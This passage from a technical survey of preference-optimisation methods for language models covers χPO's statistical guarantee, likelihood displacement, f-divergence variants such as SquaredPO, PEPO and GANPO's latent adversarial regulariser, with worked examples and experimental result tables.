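where g is again β times a sigmoid that shrinks as the pair becomes better separated. Both ratios are 1 at the start, so the first step points in exactly the same direction as DPO's. If the preferred response then doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, the upward push has a weight of 3 and the downward push 1.5. Raising the preferred response also becomes a much shorter route to a good fit. With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 1.2, DPO needs a margin of 12. χPO needs the preferred response to gain only 2.4 log units if the rejected one stays put, but if only the rejected response moves, it must still fall by 11.

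The extra term helps less once likelihood displacement has set in. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run, DPO lowered the log-likelihood of the preferred responses by an average of 11.9, which corresponds to a ratio z of about 0.000007. With both ratios that small, the χPO update is practically identical to DPO's. The extra term has to take effect early, while at least one of the two responses is still about as likely as under the reference model.

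### The guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for χPO under these assumptions:

- The two responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference model, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with true rewards between 0 and R, where R is at least 1.
- The set of candidate policies Π is finite and contains the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty. This is called realisability.
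- For every candidate policy and any two responses to a prompt, the values of β(z + log z) differ by at most V, where V is at least R.

Let n be the number of pairs, and let L stand for log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. If training finds the policy in Π with the lowest clipped loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average reward falls short of any chosen policy's by at most

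32 V e^(2R) √(2ML/n) + βM + 256 V² e^(4R) L / (βn)

Here M is the value for the chosen policy, and the bound holds simultaneously for every choice of policy. If the KL part has weight γ, βM becomes β(1 + γ)M/2.

The last two terms pull β in opposite directions. A large β holds the model back from good policies, and a small one lets it exploit errors in the reward. Huang and colleagues set

β = 32 V e^(2R) √(2L/(nM))

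which brings the total to about 96 V e^(2R) √(ML/n). (The paper prints 68 in place of 96, which does not follow from the bound above.) The shortfall therefore shrinks with 1/√n, and it depends on how well the data cover the chosen policy, whatever other policies the learner might have picked.

For a policy that always gives one response, M is 1 divided by that response's reference probability. This is 3.3 for B in the example and extremely large for one exact 300-word answer. For a policy that samples from the best tenth of the reference model's answers, M is only 10. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weak for reproducing a particular text but fairly strong for concentrating on the better part of what the reference model already produces.

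As with Liu and colleagues' theorem, the constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. With R = 1, V = 2, M = 10 and L = 10, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 20 billion pairs. The recommended β also depends on M, which nobody knows in advance. Setting β without knowing M makes the bound grow with M instead of √M. Huang and colleagues show that, when the policies come from a set of bounded reward functions, some value of β achieves the √M rate against every policy at once, but they do not know how to find that value from data.

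### Why the bound needs only one policy covered

The proof treats β(z + log z), computed from the trained model, as an estimated reward. Minimising the χPO loss then means fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. A standard result therefore bounds the estimate's mean squared error after clipping, on pairs from the reference model, by 128 R² e^(4R) L/n.

Reversing the derivation of the loss shows that the trained model is the exact optimum of the mixed-penalty objective for its own estimated reward, even when that estimate is wrong. The model therefore scores at least as well on that objective as the policy it is compared with.

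The last step is to compare estimated scores with true ones. For the chosen policy, the estimate may be too low by about √M · ε, and the penalty subtracts a further amount of order βM. For the trained model, the estimate may be too high by √M′ · ε, where M′ is its own average ratio, which could be enormous if the model has drifted far. But the penalty subtracts about βM′/2 from the trained model's score, and this grows faster than √M′ · ε, so the net overestimate is at most about ε²/(2β). The final bound therefore depends on the chosen policy's M but not on M′, which would remain under a KL penalty.

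The effect appears in the problem on which DPO with a supervised term fails. Two rare responses never appear in the data, and the learner adopts a reward function that wrongly favours one of them. With n = 1,000 pairs and β = 1/√n, or 0.032, the KL-regularised policy for that reward function gives the worthless response 99.99% of the probability on the affected prompt. The mixed-penalty policy for the same reward function gives it 0.8% and gives the safe response 99.2%.

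Huang and colleagues also use this problem to explain likelihood displacement. When β is small, DPO makes every response in the data less likely, because it moves probability to a rare response to which the learner wrongly assigns a high reward. Extrapolation by a restricted set of reward functions causes the displacement here. With the same β, χPO makes the safe response more likely.

### What the theorem leaves out

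The guarantee applies to the policy with the lowest loss among the candidates. It covers errors from limited data, but does not describe the path gradient descent takes or what happens if training stops early or gets stuck. The guarantee does not apply if no candidate matches the optimal policy for the true reward, either because the network is too small or because the judges do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

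The limit V, more than the loss on the recorded pair, stops probability from flowing to C. In the three-response example with β = 1, the values of z + log z span 2.37 under P1 and 6.12 under P2. If true rewards span at most 1.2, a V of 2.4 allows P1 but excludes both P2 and the policy above that matched P1's loss. Enforcing this limit would mean checking all pairs of possible responses, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical. Standard training code doesn't impose such a limit. Clipping the loss only removes the incentive to separate a judged pair beyond 2R.

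The version with an explicit reward model avoids V, because developers can clip the reward model's output. It replaces z in the penalty with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which cannot exceed 1/η, so a few extreme ratios cannot dominate. But it requires the separate reward model and reinforcement learning that DPO was designed to avoid.

### Summarisation experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using Pythia-1B, a small model. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries against the dataset's own on 512 prompts, and each win rate is the average of three runs.

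| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. But χPO tolerates long training and weak regularisation, both of which badly degrade DPO. In a two-pass run, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO improved and levelled off. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence at the same β. As with IPO, part of this comes from stronger regularisation, because a given β has twice the effect in χPO as in DPO at the start of training. The experiments did not test larger values of β for DPO.

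The tested loss also differed from the one in the theorem. Ratios of whole-response probabilities can be huge, and Huang and colleagues found that they sometimes made training unstable. The tested loss therefore used z^α + γ log z, with the exponent clipped to avoid numerical underflow and instability. Huang and colleagues searched over two values each of α and γ, whereas DPO has no equivalent search. Their listed settings suggest that five of the six χPO results used the fourth root of z and one used z itself. The fourth root corresponds to a divergence stronger than KL but weaker than chi-squared. Huang and colleagues expect it to have a similar guarantee with a slower rate, but do not write out the proof.

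*SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to labels that have been corrupted, or randomised to protect the judges' privacy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them* (2025) applies the same chi-squared pessimism to selecting among several answers sampled from a trained model, which requires no further training.

### Preferences that no reward can describe

The theorem assumes there is a reward to estimate. Real judges may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can reproduce such a cycle. In that case, the natural goal is a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

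Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy guarantees are impossible for this goal. They construct two problems that differ only in the judges' preferences. In each, some minimax winner is at most twice as likely as the reference model to give any response, so the data cover it well. Yet for any learning method and any number of pairs, the best opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average in at least one of the two problems. This is because a policy's standing depends on all its possible opponents. To know that a well-covered policy is unbeaten, the learner must know how it fares against responses that the data may not contain.

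An iterative version of χPO avoids this problem by making a stronger assumption. It fits a model of the preferences, then repeatedly improves a policy against its own latest version under the mixed penalty. The guarantee requires that at least one nearly best opponent to the learned policy be well covered. This demands more coverage than covering the winner alone, but much less than covering every policy.

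Changing the objective also helps. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, apply a KL penalty to both the policy and its opponent for moving away from the reference model. This penalises an opponent that relies on rare responses, which makes good guarantees possible even for cyclic preferences. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns opponents that can move away from the reference model without penalty.

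### What KL can guarantee after all

Song and colleagues suspected that KL was too weak for a single-policy guarantee. Later work has shown that whether KL is strong enough depends on how the learner estimates the reward and on what counts as success.

Wu and colleagues showed that a KL-regularised learner can use its reward estimate without pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. The data therefore cover all these policies to some degree. But the number of pairs required grows with e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and 485 million when β is 0.05.

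Adding pessimism removes the exponential factor. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) fit a reward function to recorded scores, subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each response's estimated reward, and use the result as r in the usual formula, π_ref · exp(r/β). The number of samples needed for a shortfall of ε is then proportional to D/(βε), where D measures how well the data cover the optimal policy alone. Halving the shortfall therefore takes twice as much data, rather than the four times as much needed under the usual 1/ε² requirement.

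Zhao and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most 1/β times the squared error of the estimate, averaged over the responses of some policy between the learned one and the optimal one. Without pessimism, that policy is unknown, so the data must cover every policy it could be. If pessimism ensures that the estimate is never too high, the average is largest at the optimal policy, so the data need to cover only that one. They also prove that, for any method, the required sample size is multiplied by a coverage factor of this kind.

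The result is stronger for chi-squared and other divergences whose f curves upward at least as fast as some parabola, because the learner then needs neither pessimistic estimates nor any coverage condition. In simulations and a test on images of handwritten digits, the reference policy's coverage affected the shortfall under KL but made little difference under chi-squared once there was enough data.

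Zhao and colleagues' result does not depend on coverage, while Huang and colleagues' theorem does, because the two measure different things. Zhao and colleagues include the penalty in the score, so a policy loses little by staying near the reference model. Comparing plain rewards requires adding back β times the chosen policy's chi-squared divergence. The shortfall then has one part that shrinks like 1/(βn) and another that grows like βM. The best β makes their sum proportional to √(M/n), which matches Huang and colleagues' rate, including its dependence on coverage.

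Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, nearly settle the KL question for problems with a limited list of prompts and responses. With S prompts, A responses and a largest ratio K between the optimal policy and the reference model, the best achievable shortfall is, up to logarithmic factors,

SAK/(βn) when β is above √(SAK/n), and √(SAK/n) when it is below

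The method that achieves this subtracts an allowance inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times a response appears in the data, so a response seen four times gets an allowance five times as large as one seen a hundred times. For the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a similarly fast rate, also using pessimistic estimates.

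So a single-policy guarantee is possible with a KL penalty if something else provides the pessimism. DPO has no other source of pessimism. The uncertainty allowances are also hard to apply to language models. Almost every full answer appears in the data once or not at all, so counting is useless and developers would need a rougher substitute.

### When other models wrote the data

All these guarantees assume that the recorded responses come from the reference model. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out that this is often false. The responses in UltraFeedback come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and nobody outside the companies that own the proprietary models can compute the probabilities those models assign. The ratio z then measures distance from the wrong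 distribution. A response could be common in the data but rare under the reference model, and χPO would then penalise it heavily despite ample evidence about its quality.

Their method, PEPO, bases its pessimism on disagreement between models. It splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small set of added weights on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To combine the resulting models, it corrects their probabilities for each model's overall level, gives each response the lowest corrected value, and rescales the results to sum to one. A response becomes likely only if every model gives it a relatively high probability, and models trained on different data should differ most where the data are least informative.

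The guarantee depends on how well the actual data cover a single policy, and the learner doesn't need to know the data's distribution or the coverage factor. However, it holds only for finite sets of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses. χPO's theorem allows general sets of policies but requires data from the reference model. Barla and colleagues list as an open problem finding a method that allows general sets of policies without requiring data from the reference model.

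The comparison used UltraFeedback, which violates χPO's assumption. The figures are win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points.

| Model | DPO with supervised term | χPO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69.7% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |

χPO beat the supervised term clearly on Mistral, and the two were level on Llama. Each figure comes from the method's best pass through the data, so the comparison shows peak quality and says little about stability. PEPO's lead also has a running cost, because generating an answer requires all the models in the set. Exact sampling was slow, so these results use an approximation that combines the models one token at a time, which the theorem does not cover. PEPO also produces no single set of weights, so developers cannot use its output as the starting point for further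 training.

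## Divergences chosen to prevent falling probabilities

Huang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence to obtain a statistical guarantee. The choice of divergence also determines how the loss treats a simultaneous fall in the probabilities of both responses in a pair, so a suitable divergence might prevent likelihood displacement without adding a term to the loss.

### DPO with other divergences

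The general recipe is older than χPO. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived the reward formula behind it, β f′(z) plus a constant, for a whole class of f-divergences, where z is again π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The formula leads to the f-DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β · [f′(z_w) − f′(z_l)])

Their theorem assumes that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, that f′ is invertible, and that f′ is undefined at z = 0. The last condition ensures that the optimal policy also gives every response a nonzero probability. If it gave a response zero probability, the reward formula for that response would contain an extra unknown term, which would not cancel between the two responses in a pair.

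Wang and colleagues wanted more varied answers, since models trained with a KL penalty tend to concentrate on a few. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgements using several divergences. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the trained model π and the reference model π_ref with their average, and the α-divergences lie between KL(π‖π_ref) and the reversed KL(π_ref‖π).

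| Divergence | Preference accuracy | Entropy of answers | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref), as in DPO | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence gave slightly more variety with almost no loss of accuracy, while the reversed divergence had accuracy close to chance. These 2023 results come from a small model and don't include the probabilities of the preferred responses.

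Wang and colleagues also prove that training can raise a model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, by at most 2√(2 KL), averaged over prompts. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence passes 0.125.

The three-response example shows how each divergence affects displacement. The table gives the value of the bracketed term in the f-DPO loss for P1 and P2. A larger value means a lower loss.

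| Divergence | f′(z), up to a constant | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | log z | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Chi-squared plus KL (χPO) | z + log z | 2.37 | 1.44 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2z/(1 + z)) | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | −1/z | 1.40 | 7.00 |

With the last two divergences, the loss is lower for the displaced policy, P2, even though the divergences are larger for it. The reversed KL, for example, is 0.12 for P1 and 0.93 for P2. This is possible because the f-DPO loss never computes the full divergence and uses f′ only to convert two probabilities into a difference in reward.

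The effect of a shared fall in probability depends on where f′ is steep. Suppose the probabilities of both responses halve. Under KL, f′ drops by the same amount for each, so the gap between the two values doesn't change. The curve −1/z gets steeper as z shrinks, and the rejected response usually has the smaller z, so its value drops further and the gap widens. For χPO, the curve z + log z drops more at large z, so the gap narrows.

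The training step shows the same thing. It moves the parameters along

g · [z_w f″(z_w) ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − z_l f″(z_l) ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

where g is β times a sigmoid that shrinks as the bracket grows. Changing f changes only the weights on the two gradients. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) finds this pattern across many preference losses, which share their local update directions and differ only in scalar weights.

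### Two tests for a divergence

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, February 2026) proposes one test for whether a function f can be used in f-DPO and another for whether it should be.

To pass the first test, the slope f′(z) must go to −∞ as z approaches zero. If a policy gives some response no probability, moving a tiny amount ε onto that response changes the average reward by at most a fixed multiple of ε. With an infinite slope at zero, the penalty falls by more than any such multiple, so the move improves the policy. The optimal policy therefore gives every response some probability, and the substitution works. If the slope at zero is finite, a large enough reward for one response can make it optimal to give another no probability. Chi-squared alone fails for this reason, because its slope at zero is −1.

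Pipano and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when f is smooth and its slope has a limit at zero. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they don't assume that f is convex.

The second test, that the minimum of f must lie at 1 or above, rests on two lemmas. Lemma 1 shows that the f-DPO loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses that appear in the data for a prompt and left all others free. The derivation compares only the slopes at the two responses in a pair, so the penalty on other responses does not affect the loss.

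In the three-response example, this restricted penalty would cover A and B but not C. With the KL version of f and β = 1, P2 is the exact optimum as soon as C's reward is 0.10 above B's. Under the full KL penalty, that gap would have to be 2.15.

Lemma 2 describes the optimal policies under the restricted penalty. Suppose f has its only global minimum at c, with c at most 1, and at least one unseen response has a reward as high as any response in the data. Then every optimal policy satisfies

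π(y|x) ≤ c · π_ref(y|x)

for every response y in the data, preferred or rejected. The proof is short. If a policy gives such a response more than c times its reference probability, cut it back to c times and move the difference to the best unseen response. The average reward doesn't fall, the penalty on y drops to its minimum, and the unseen response incurs no penalty, so the original policy wasn't optimal. The assumption about rewards is mild, since a typical file contains two responses per prompt and the unseen ones include everything else the model could write. Asadi and colleagues had proved a similar result for DPO alone.

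To find c, set the slope of f to zero:

- For KL, f(z) = z log z and the slope is log z + 1, so c = 1/e, or 0.368.
- For χPO's mixture, f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z and the slope is z + log z, so c is about 0.567.
- For SquaredPO, the method that Pipano and colleagues propose, f(z) = ½(log z)² and the slope is (log z)/z, so c = 1.

Suppose that β is 1, that B's reward is 1.2 above A's and that C's equals B's. The optimal policies under the restricted penalty are then:

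| Version of f | c | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.368 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.567 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The KL row is nearly P2. With SquaredPO, the preferred response B keeps its original probability, and C gains only what A loses.

A minimum at 1 therefore removes a forced fall in probability, but it doesn't produce a rise, because with c = 1 the lemma still caps every response in the data at its reference probability. Probabilities can also still fall. If C's reward were 1 above B's, B's probability would drop to 0.17 even with SquaredPO. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues acknowledge in *SquaredPO*, the slides for their conference talk, that the test is necessary but not sufficient.

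### The minimum depends on how f is written

The second test has a more basic problem. Adding a multiple of z − 1 to f moves the minimum of f without changing the loss or the full divergence. The loss stays the same because it uses only differences in f′, and the divergence stays the same because z averages 1 under the reference model.

The function f(z) = z log z − z + 1 gives the ordinary KL divergence and the ordinary DPO loss, but its slope is log z and its minimum is at 1, so DPO written this way passes both tests. With this f, B would stay at 0.30 under the restricted penalty instead of falling to 0.11. Conversely, adding z − 1 to SquaredPO's f moves its minimum from 1 to 0.567, which makes SquaredPO fail.

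So c isn't a property of the loss. By Lemma 1, each loss corresponds to a restricted objective, but many such objectives share one loss, and their optimal policies can differ widely. The lemmas establish that an f-DPO loss alone doesn't determine whether the penalty covered unseen responses, but they don't justify ranking DPO, χPO and SquaredPO by their values of c. Any measured difference between the methods therefore needs another explanation.

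### The SquaredPO loss

Putting f′(z) = (log z)/z into the f-DPO formula gives

L = −log σ(β_w log z_w − β_l log z_l), with β_w = β/z_w and β_l = β/z_l

This is DPO with a separate, adaptive β for each response and no extra setting to tune. If the preferred response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its β becomes ten times as large. Pipano and colleagues expect this to strengthen the regularisation and counteract the fall.

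The rejected response's β changes in the same way, however. The calculation for the three-response example, with β = 1, shows the consequence:

| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response B, adaptive β | 0.6 | 3 |
| B, log-ratio | 0.511 | −1.099 |
| B, product of the two | 0.31 | −3.30 |
| Rejected response A, adaptive β | 2 | 10 |
| A, log-ratio | −0.693 | −2.303 |
| A, product of the two | −1.39 | −23.03 |
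| B's product minus A's | 1.69 | 19.73 |
| Loss | 0.169 | 0.000000003 |

On this pair, the loss strongly favours the displaced policy. From P1 to P2, B's fall reduces the difference by 3.60, as intended, but A's fall increases it by 21.64.

The full divergence behind SquaredPO would have led to the right choice, since it is 0.14 for P1 and 1.41 for P2. But it would still do little to stop a model from moving probability onto rare responses. If a model moves half its probability onto a one-in-a-million response, this divergence is only 0.24, compared with 6.2 for KL.

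The preferred response can also contribute little to the reward difference, because (log z)/z peaks at 0.368, when z is e (about 2.7), and then declines. Raising the preferred response beyond about 2.7 times its reference probability therefore increases the loss, and a response that doubles in probability has the same implied reward, 0.347β, as one that quadruples. This is a drawback of giving up convexity, and it means that nearly all of a large reward difference has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. The method also has no counterpart to χPO's statistical guarantee.

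Training may still not reach P2. If each response had its own adjustable score, the first step would be identical to DPO's, and when the difference reached 1.69 the probabilities would be roughly 0.20 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.33 for C. As with DPO, displacement depends on the parameters that responses share.

### Experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with β = 0.01 for every method. They trained small adapters and left the main weights frozen. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the starting model's. The win rates have margins of error between 0.7 and 1.3 points.

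| Method | After one pass | After two passes | After four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO clearly holds up better under long training than DPO, and somewhat better than χPO. But a win rate of 50% means no change from the starting model, and none of the three methods clearly exceeded 50% at any point. Part of SquaredPO's stability may come from changing the model less. After one pass through the data, the three methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks. Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores were 29.2% for SquaredPO, 29.3% for χPO and 29.6% for DPO, and MT-Bench scores were all between 7.90 and 7.93.

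The measured log-ratios look better for SquaredPO than the example suggests. Preferred responses still lost probability on average, but much less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. The gap between the two methods widened with further training.

Pipano and colleagues also followed individual preferred responses. Among those that had lost probability after the first pass, they counted how many kept falling in every later one:

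| Model and data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Reddit summaries | 99.63% | 4.21% |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 35.57% | 1.64% |

The small value of β probably explains much of this. If the preferred response's probability stays fixed, SquaredPO's loss falls to 0.01 once the rejected response has lost 4.6 log units, because the adaptive β has grown a hundredfold by then. DPO's loss reaches 0.01 only at a margin of 460. SquaredPO's downward push on the rejected response first grows, to about 70 times its starting strength at a loss of 3.5 log units, but by 5.5 it is less than a hundredth of its starting strength. DPO's push is still half its starting strength at a margin of 110. SquaredPO therefore stops pushing on a pair early, before the rejected response can pull the preferred one down very far. IPO is similar in that its gradient vanishes at a finite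 target.

The adaptive β also works as intended when the preferred response's log-probability has fallen further than the rejected one's. If the preferred response has lost 5 log units and the rejected one 4, the upward push on the preferred response is nearly 1,800 times its starting strength and more than three times the downward push on the rejected one. That could explain why so few preferred responses kept falling. If the losses are swapped, the downward push is larger than the upward push by the same factor.

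The experiments can't separate these effects from the choice of β. Pipano and colleagues took 0.01 from common practice for DPO and didn't tune it for SquaredPO, so the results may understate what SquaredPO can do in a single pass. They also didn't try a larger β for DPO, which would have made DPO stop widening the margin at a smaller value and might have prevented some of the decline over four passes.

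## Penalising changes in the model's internal representations

The regularisers described so far, including the explicit KL penalty, measure drift through the probabilities of responses or tokens, which carry no information about meaning. Suppose a reference model splits its answers evenly between two sentences, and training shifts the split to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.37 whether the two sentences mean the same thing ("The meeting is at noon" and "We meet at 12") or the opposite ("The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is unsafe for children").

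*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (January 2026) proposes measuring drift inside the model instead. Its method, GANPO, penalises differences between the latent representations of the trained model and those of the reference model. A latent representation is a list of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, such as the hidden embeddings in Razin and colleagues' analysis. A language model computes one for each token, and in Llama-3-8B each list has 4,096 numbers.

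The penalty is meant to follow meaning more closely than wording, in the hope that texts with similar meanings have similar representations. This is only partly true, because representations near the output also encode which word comes next. Representations can also change without affecting behaviour. For example, rotating the final representations and the output weights together changes the representations but leaves every probability the same.

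### Training against a discriminator

Neither model assigns a probability to a representation, so there is no log-ratio to average. GANPO solves this with an approach from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces imitations and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real examples. In GANPO, the language model being trained is the generator, so its representations are the imitations, and the reference model's representations are the real examples.

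At each training step, both models process prompts and responses from the stored preference data, which gives one representation per token from each model. Neither model generates new text. The discriminator compresses each token's representation, passes the sequence through a small Transformer (the type of network that language models use), averages over the tokens and outputs a single score. The Transformer has two layers in the experiments with Gemma2-2B and four in those with Llama-3-8B. In the published code, the larger version has about 16 million parameters, or 0.2% as many as Llama-3-8B.

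The discriminator's update raises the scores of the reference model's representations relative to those of the trained model. The language model's update lowers

L = L_preference + λ · L_adversarial

where L_preference is the DPO or SimPO loss, λ is 1, and L_adversarial is low when the discriminator mistakes the trained model's representations for the reference model's. The discriminator learns at half the language model's rate. Representations are continuous, so gradients pass from the discriminator's score straight into the language model. They could not pass through sampled words in this way, because choosing a word is a discrete step.

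The full objective, which the researchers call dual-contrastive, is also meant to guide the model towards high-quality responses, so the adversarial term may do more than keep the model near its starting point.

The researchers considered using a stronger model, instead of the reference model, as the source of real examples. They argue that its representations would differ so much from the trained model's that the discriminator would learn superficial differences in style and soon stop providing a useful training signal. Running a second large model would also take more compute, whereas DPO already needs the reference model. They acknowledge that the trained model may inherit the reference model's flaws.

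A latent penalty can detect some changes in responses outside the pair, even though it uses only stored text. If A, B and C in the three-response example are single tokens, the final representation at the end of the prompt determines all three probabilities. P1 and P2 therefore need different representations there, although their DPO losses are equal. In longer answers, the final representation at each point in the stored text determines only the probabilities for the next token. If a model departs from that text and makes a mistake twenty words later, the penalty does not directly measure the mistake.

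### The divergence behind the game

GANPO uses a relativistic average discriminator, a design from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). It compares each representation's score with the average score of the opposite group. Write C(h) for the score of representation h, and m_ref and m_θ for the average scores of the reference model's and the trained model's representations. The discriminator tries to maximise

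(average of log σ(C(h) − m_θ) over the reference model's h) + (average of log σ(m_ref − C(h)) over the trained model's h)

If the two groups are indistinguishable, the classifier does best by giving everything the same score, which makes the sum −log 4. The sum approaches zero if the classifier can separate the groups completely, so adding log 4 gives a scale from 0 to 1.386.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2019), in *On Relativistic f-Divergences*, proves that the highest value any function C can reach on this scale is a true divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) explains a similar link between the original GAN objective and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The relativistic average divergence is stricter, because whenever it shrinks to zero, the original GAN's divergence does too, but the reverse need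 not hold.

A real discriminator cannot try every function, so it gives only a lower bound on the divergence. Suppose half of the reference model's representations are of some type, but only a tenth of the trained model's are. The best discriminator scores this type about 3.8 higher than the rest, and the divergence is 0.59. A half-trained discriminator that scores it only 1 higher gives an estimate of 0.32. The language model can reduce this estimate by exploiting the discriminator's mistakes, without reducing the real divergence. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) makes a similar point about ordinary GANs, where an imperfect discriminator cannot guarantee that the generator is moving in the right direction.

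A perfect discriminator would be no better here. Each model turns a text into a fixed representation, and a tiny update to the weights changes nearly all of these representations. An unrestricted C could give a high score to every vector from the reference model and a low score to every vector from the trained one. The divergence would jump from 0 to 1.386 after one update and stay there, however far the model drifted. Jolicoeur-Martineau's definition avoids this by requiring both distributions to have the same set of possible outcomes, but the two models' representations generally do not meet that condition.

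GANPO can work because its discriminator is small and uses spectral normalisation in its input and output layers, which restricts how much those layers can magnify differences between their inputs. Small changes in the representations therefore tend to produce small changes in the score. The quantity the penalty measures depends on this particular network, which the theorem does not describe.

The divergence also compares two collections of representations without matching them text by text. If a model swapped its representations of two equally common texts, the collections would be the same, so the divergence would be zero even though the model's behaviour on both texts would have changed.

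### Scores and training time

The researchers trained Gemma2-2B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both released in 2024, for one pass over UltraFeedback. They added GANPO to DPO (β = 0.1) and to SimPO. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 scores.

| Model and loss | Without GANPO | With GANPO | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, DPO | 27.8% | 29.7% | 4% |
| Gemma2-2B, SimPO | 36.0% | 36.7% | 50% |
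| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 32.3% | 33.9% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 48.3% | 50.5% | 34% |

GANPO improved all four scores without making the answers noticeably longer. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and no single gain is convincing. Switching from DPO to SimPO made a much larger difference than adding GANPO to either. The extra time was small with DPO but not with SimPO, probably because SimPO normally runs without a reference model and GANPO needs one.

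Other abilities hardly changed. Gemma2-2B scored 48.7% on GSM8K with GANPO and 48.4% with DPO, a difference of about four questions. Results on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness were also within half a point of DPO's.

The researchers also varied the discriminator on Gemma2-2B:

| Penalty on representations | Length-corrected score |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 27.8% |
| Fixed squared difference | 27.0% |
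| Simple feed-forward discriminator | 27.5% |
| Transformer discriminator | 29.7% |

Penalising the squared difference from the reference model's representations scored slightly below plain DPO, which suggests that staying close to those representations is not enough. The gain seems to depend on what the Transformer learns about whole sequences, though it could also come from the part of the objective that favours good responses.

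Adding GANPO also produced larger margins than using the loss alone, with both models and both losses. The researchers see this as clearer separation of good and bad responses, but it also means that GANPO does not restrain the margin as IPO does. Margins don't show whether the preferred responses gained or lost probability, so GANPO's effect on likelihood displacement is unknown. The experiments did not compare GANPO with an explicit KL penalty, a supervised term or χPO.

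### Robustness to random sampling

The strongest results come from tests at higher temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly the model samples tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token. At one, it samples from its unaltered probabilities, and higher values make unlikely tokens more common.

The researchers tested Gemma2-2B at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, with a separate reward model as the judge. GANPO's advantage over DPO widened at temperatures of 1 and above. On the instruction-following test IFEval, DPO's accuracy fell by nearly 20% as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, while GANPO's fell less.

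The result at a temperature of 1 is the most relevant to displacement, because sampling exposes probability that has moved onto bad alternatives, while always picking the most likely token can hide it. GANPO may have kept more probability on sensible text. But a model that simply concentrated its probability on fewer tokens would also perform better at high temperatures, so distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing how spread out the two models' distributions are.

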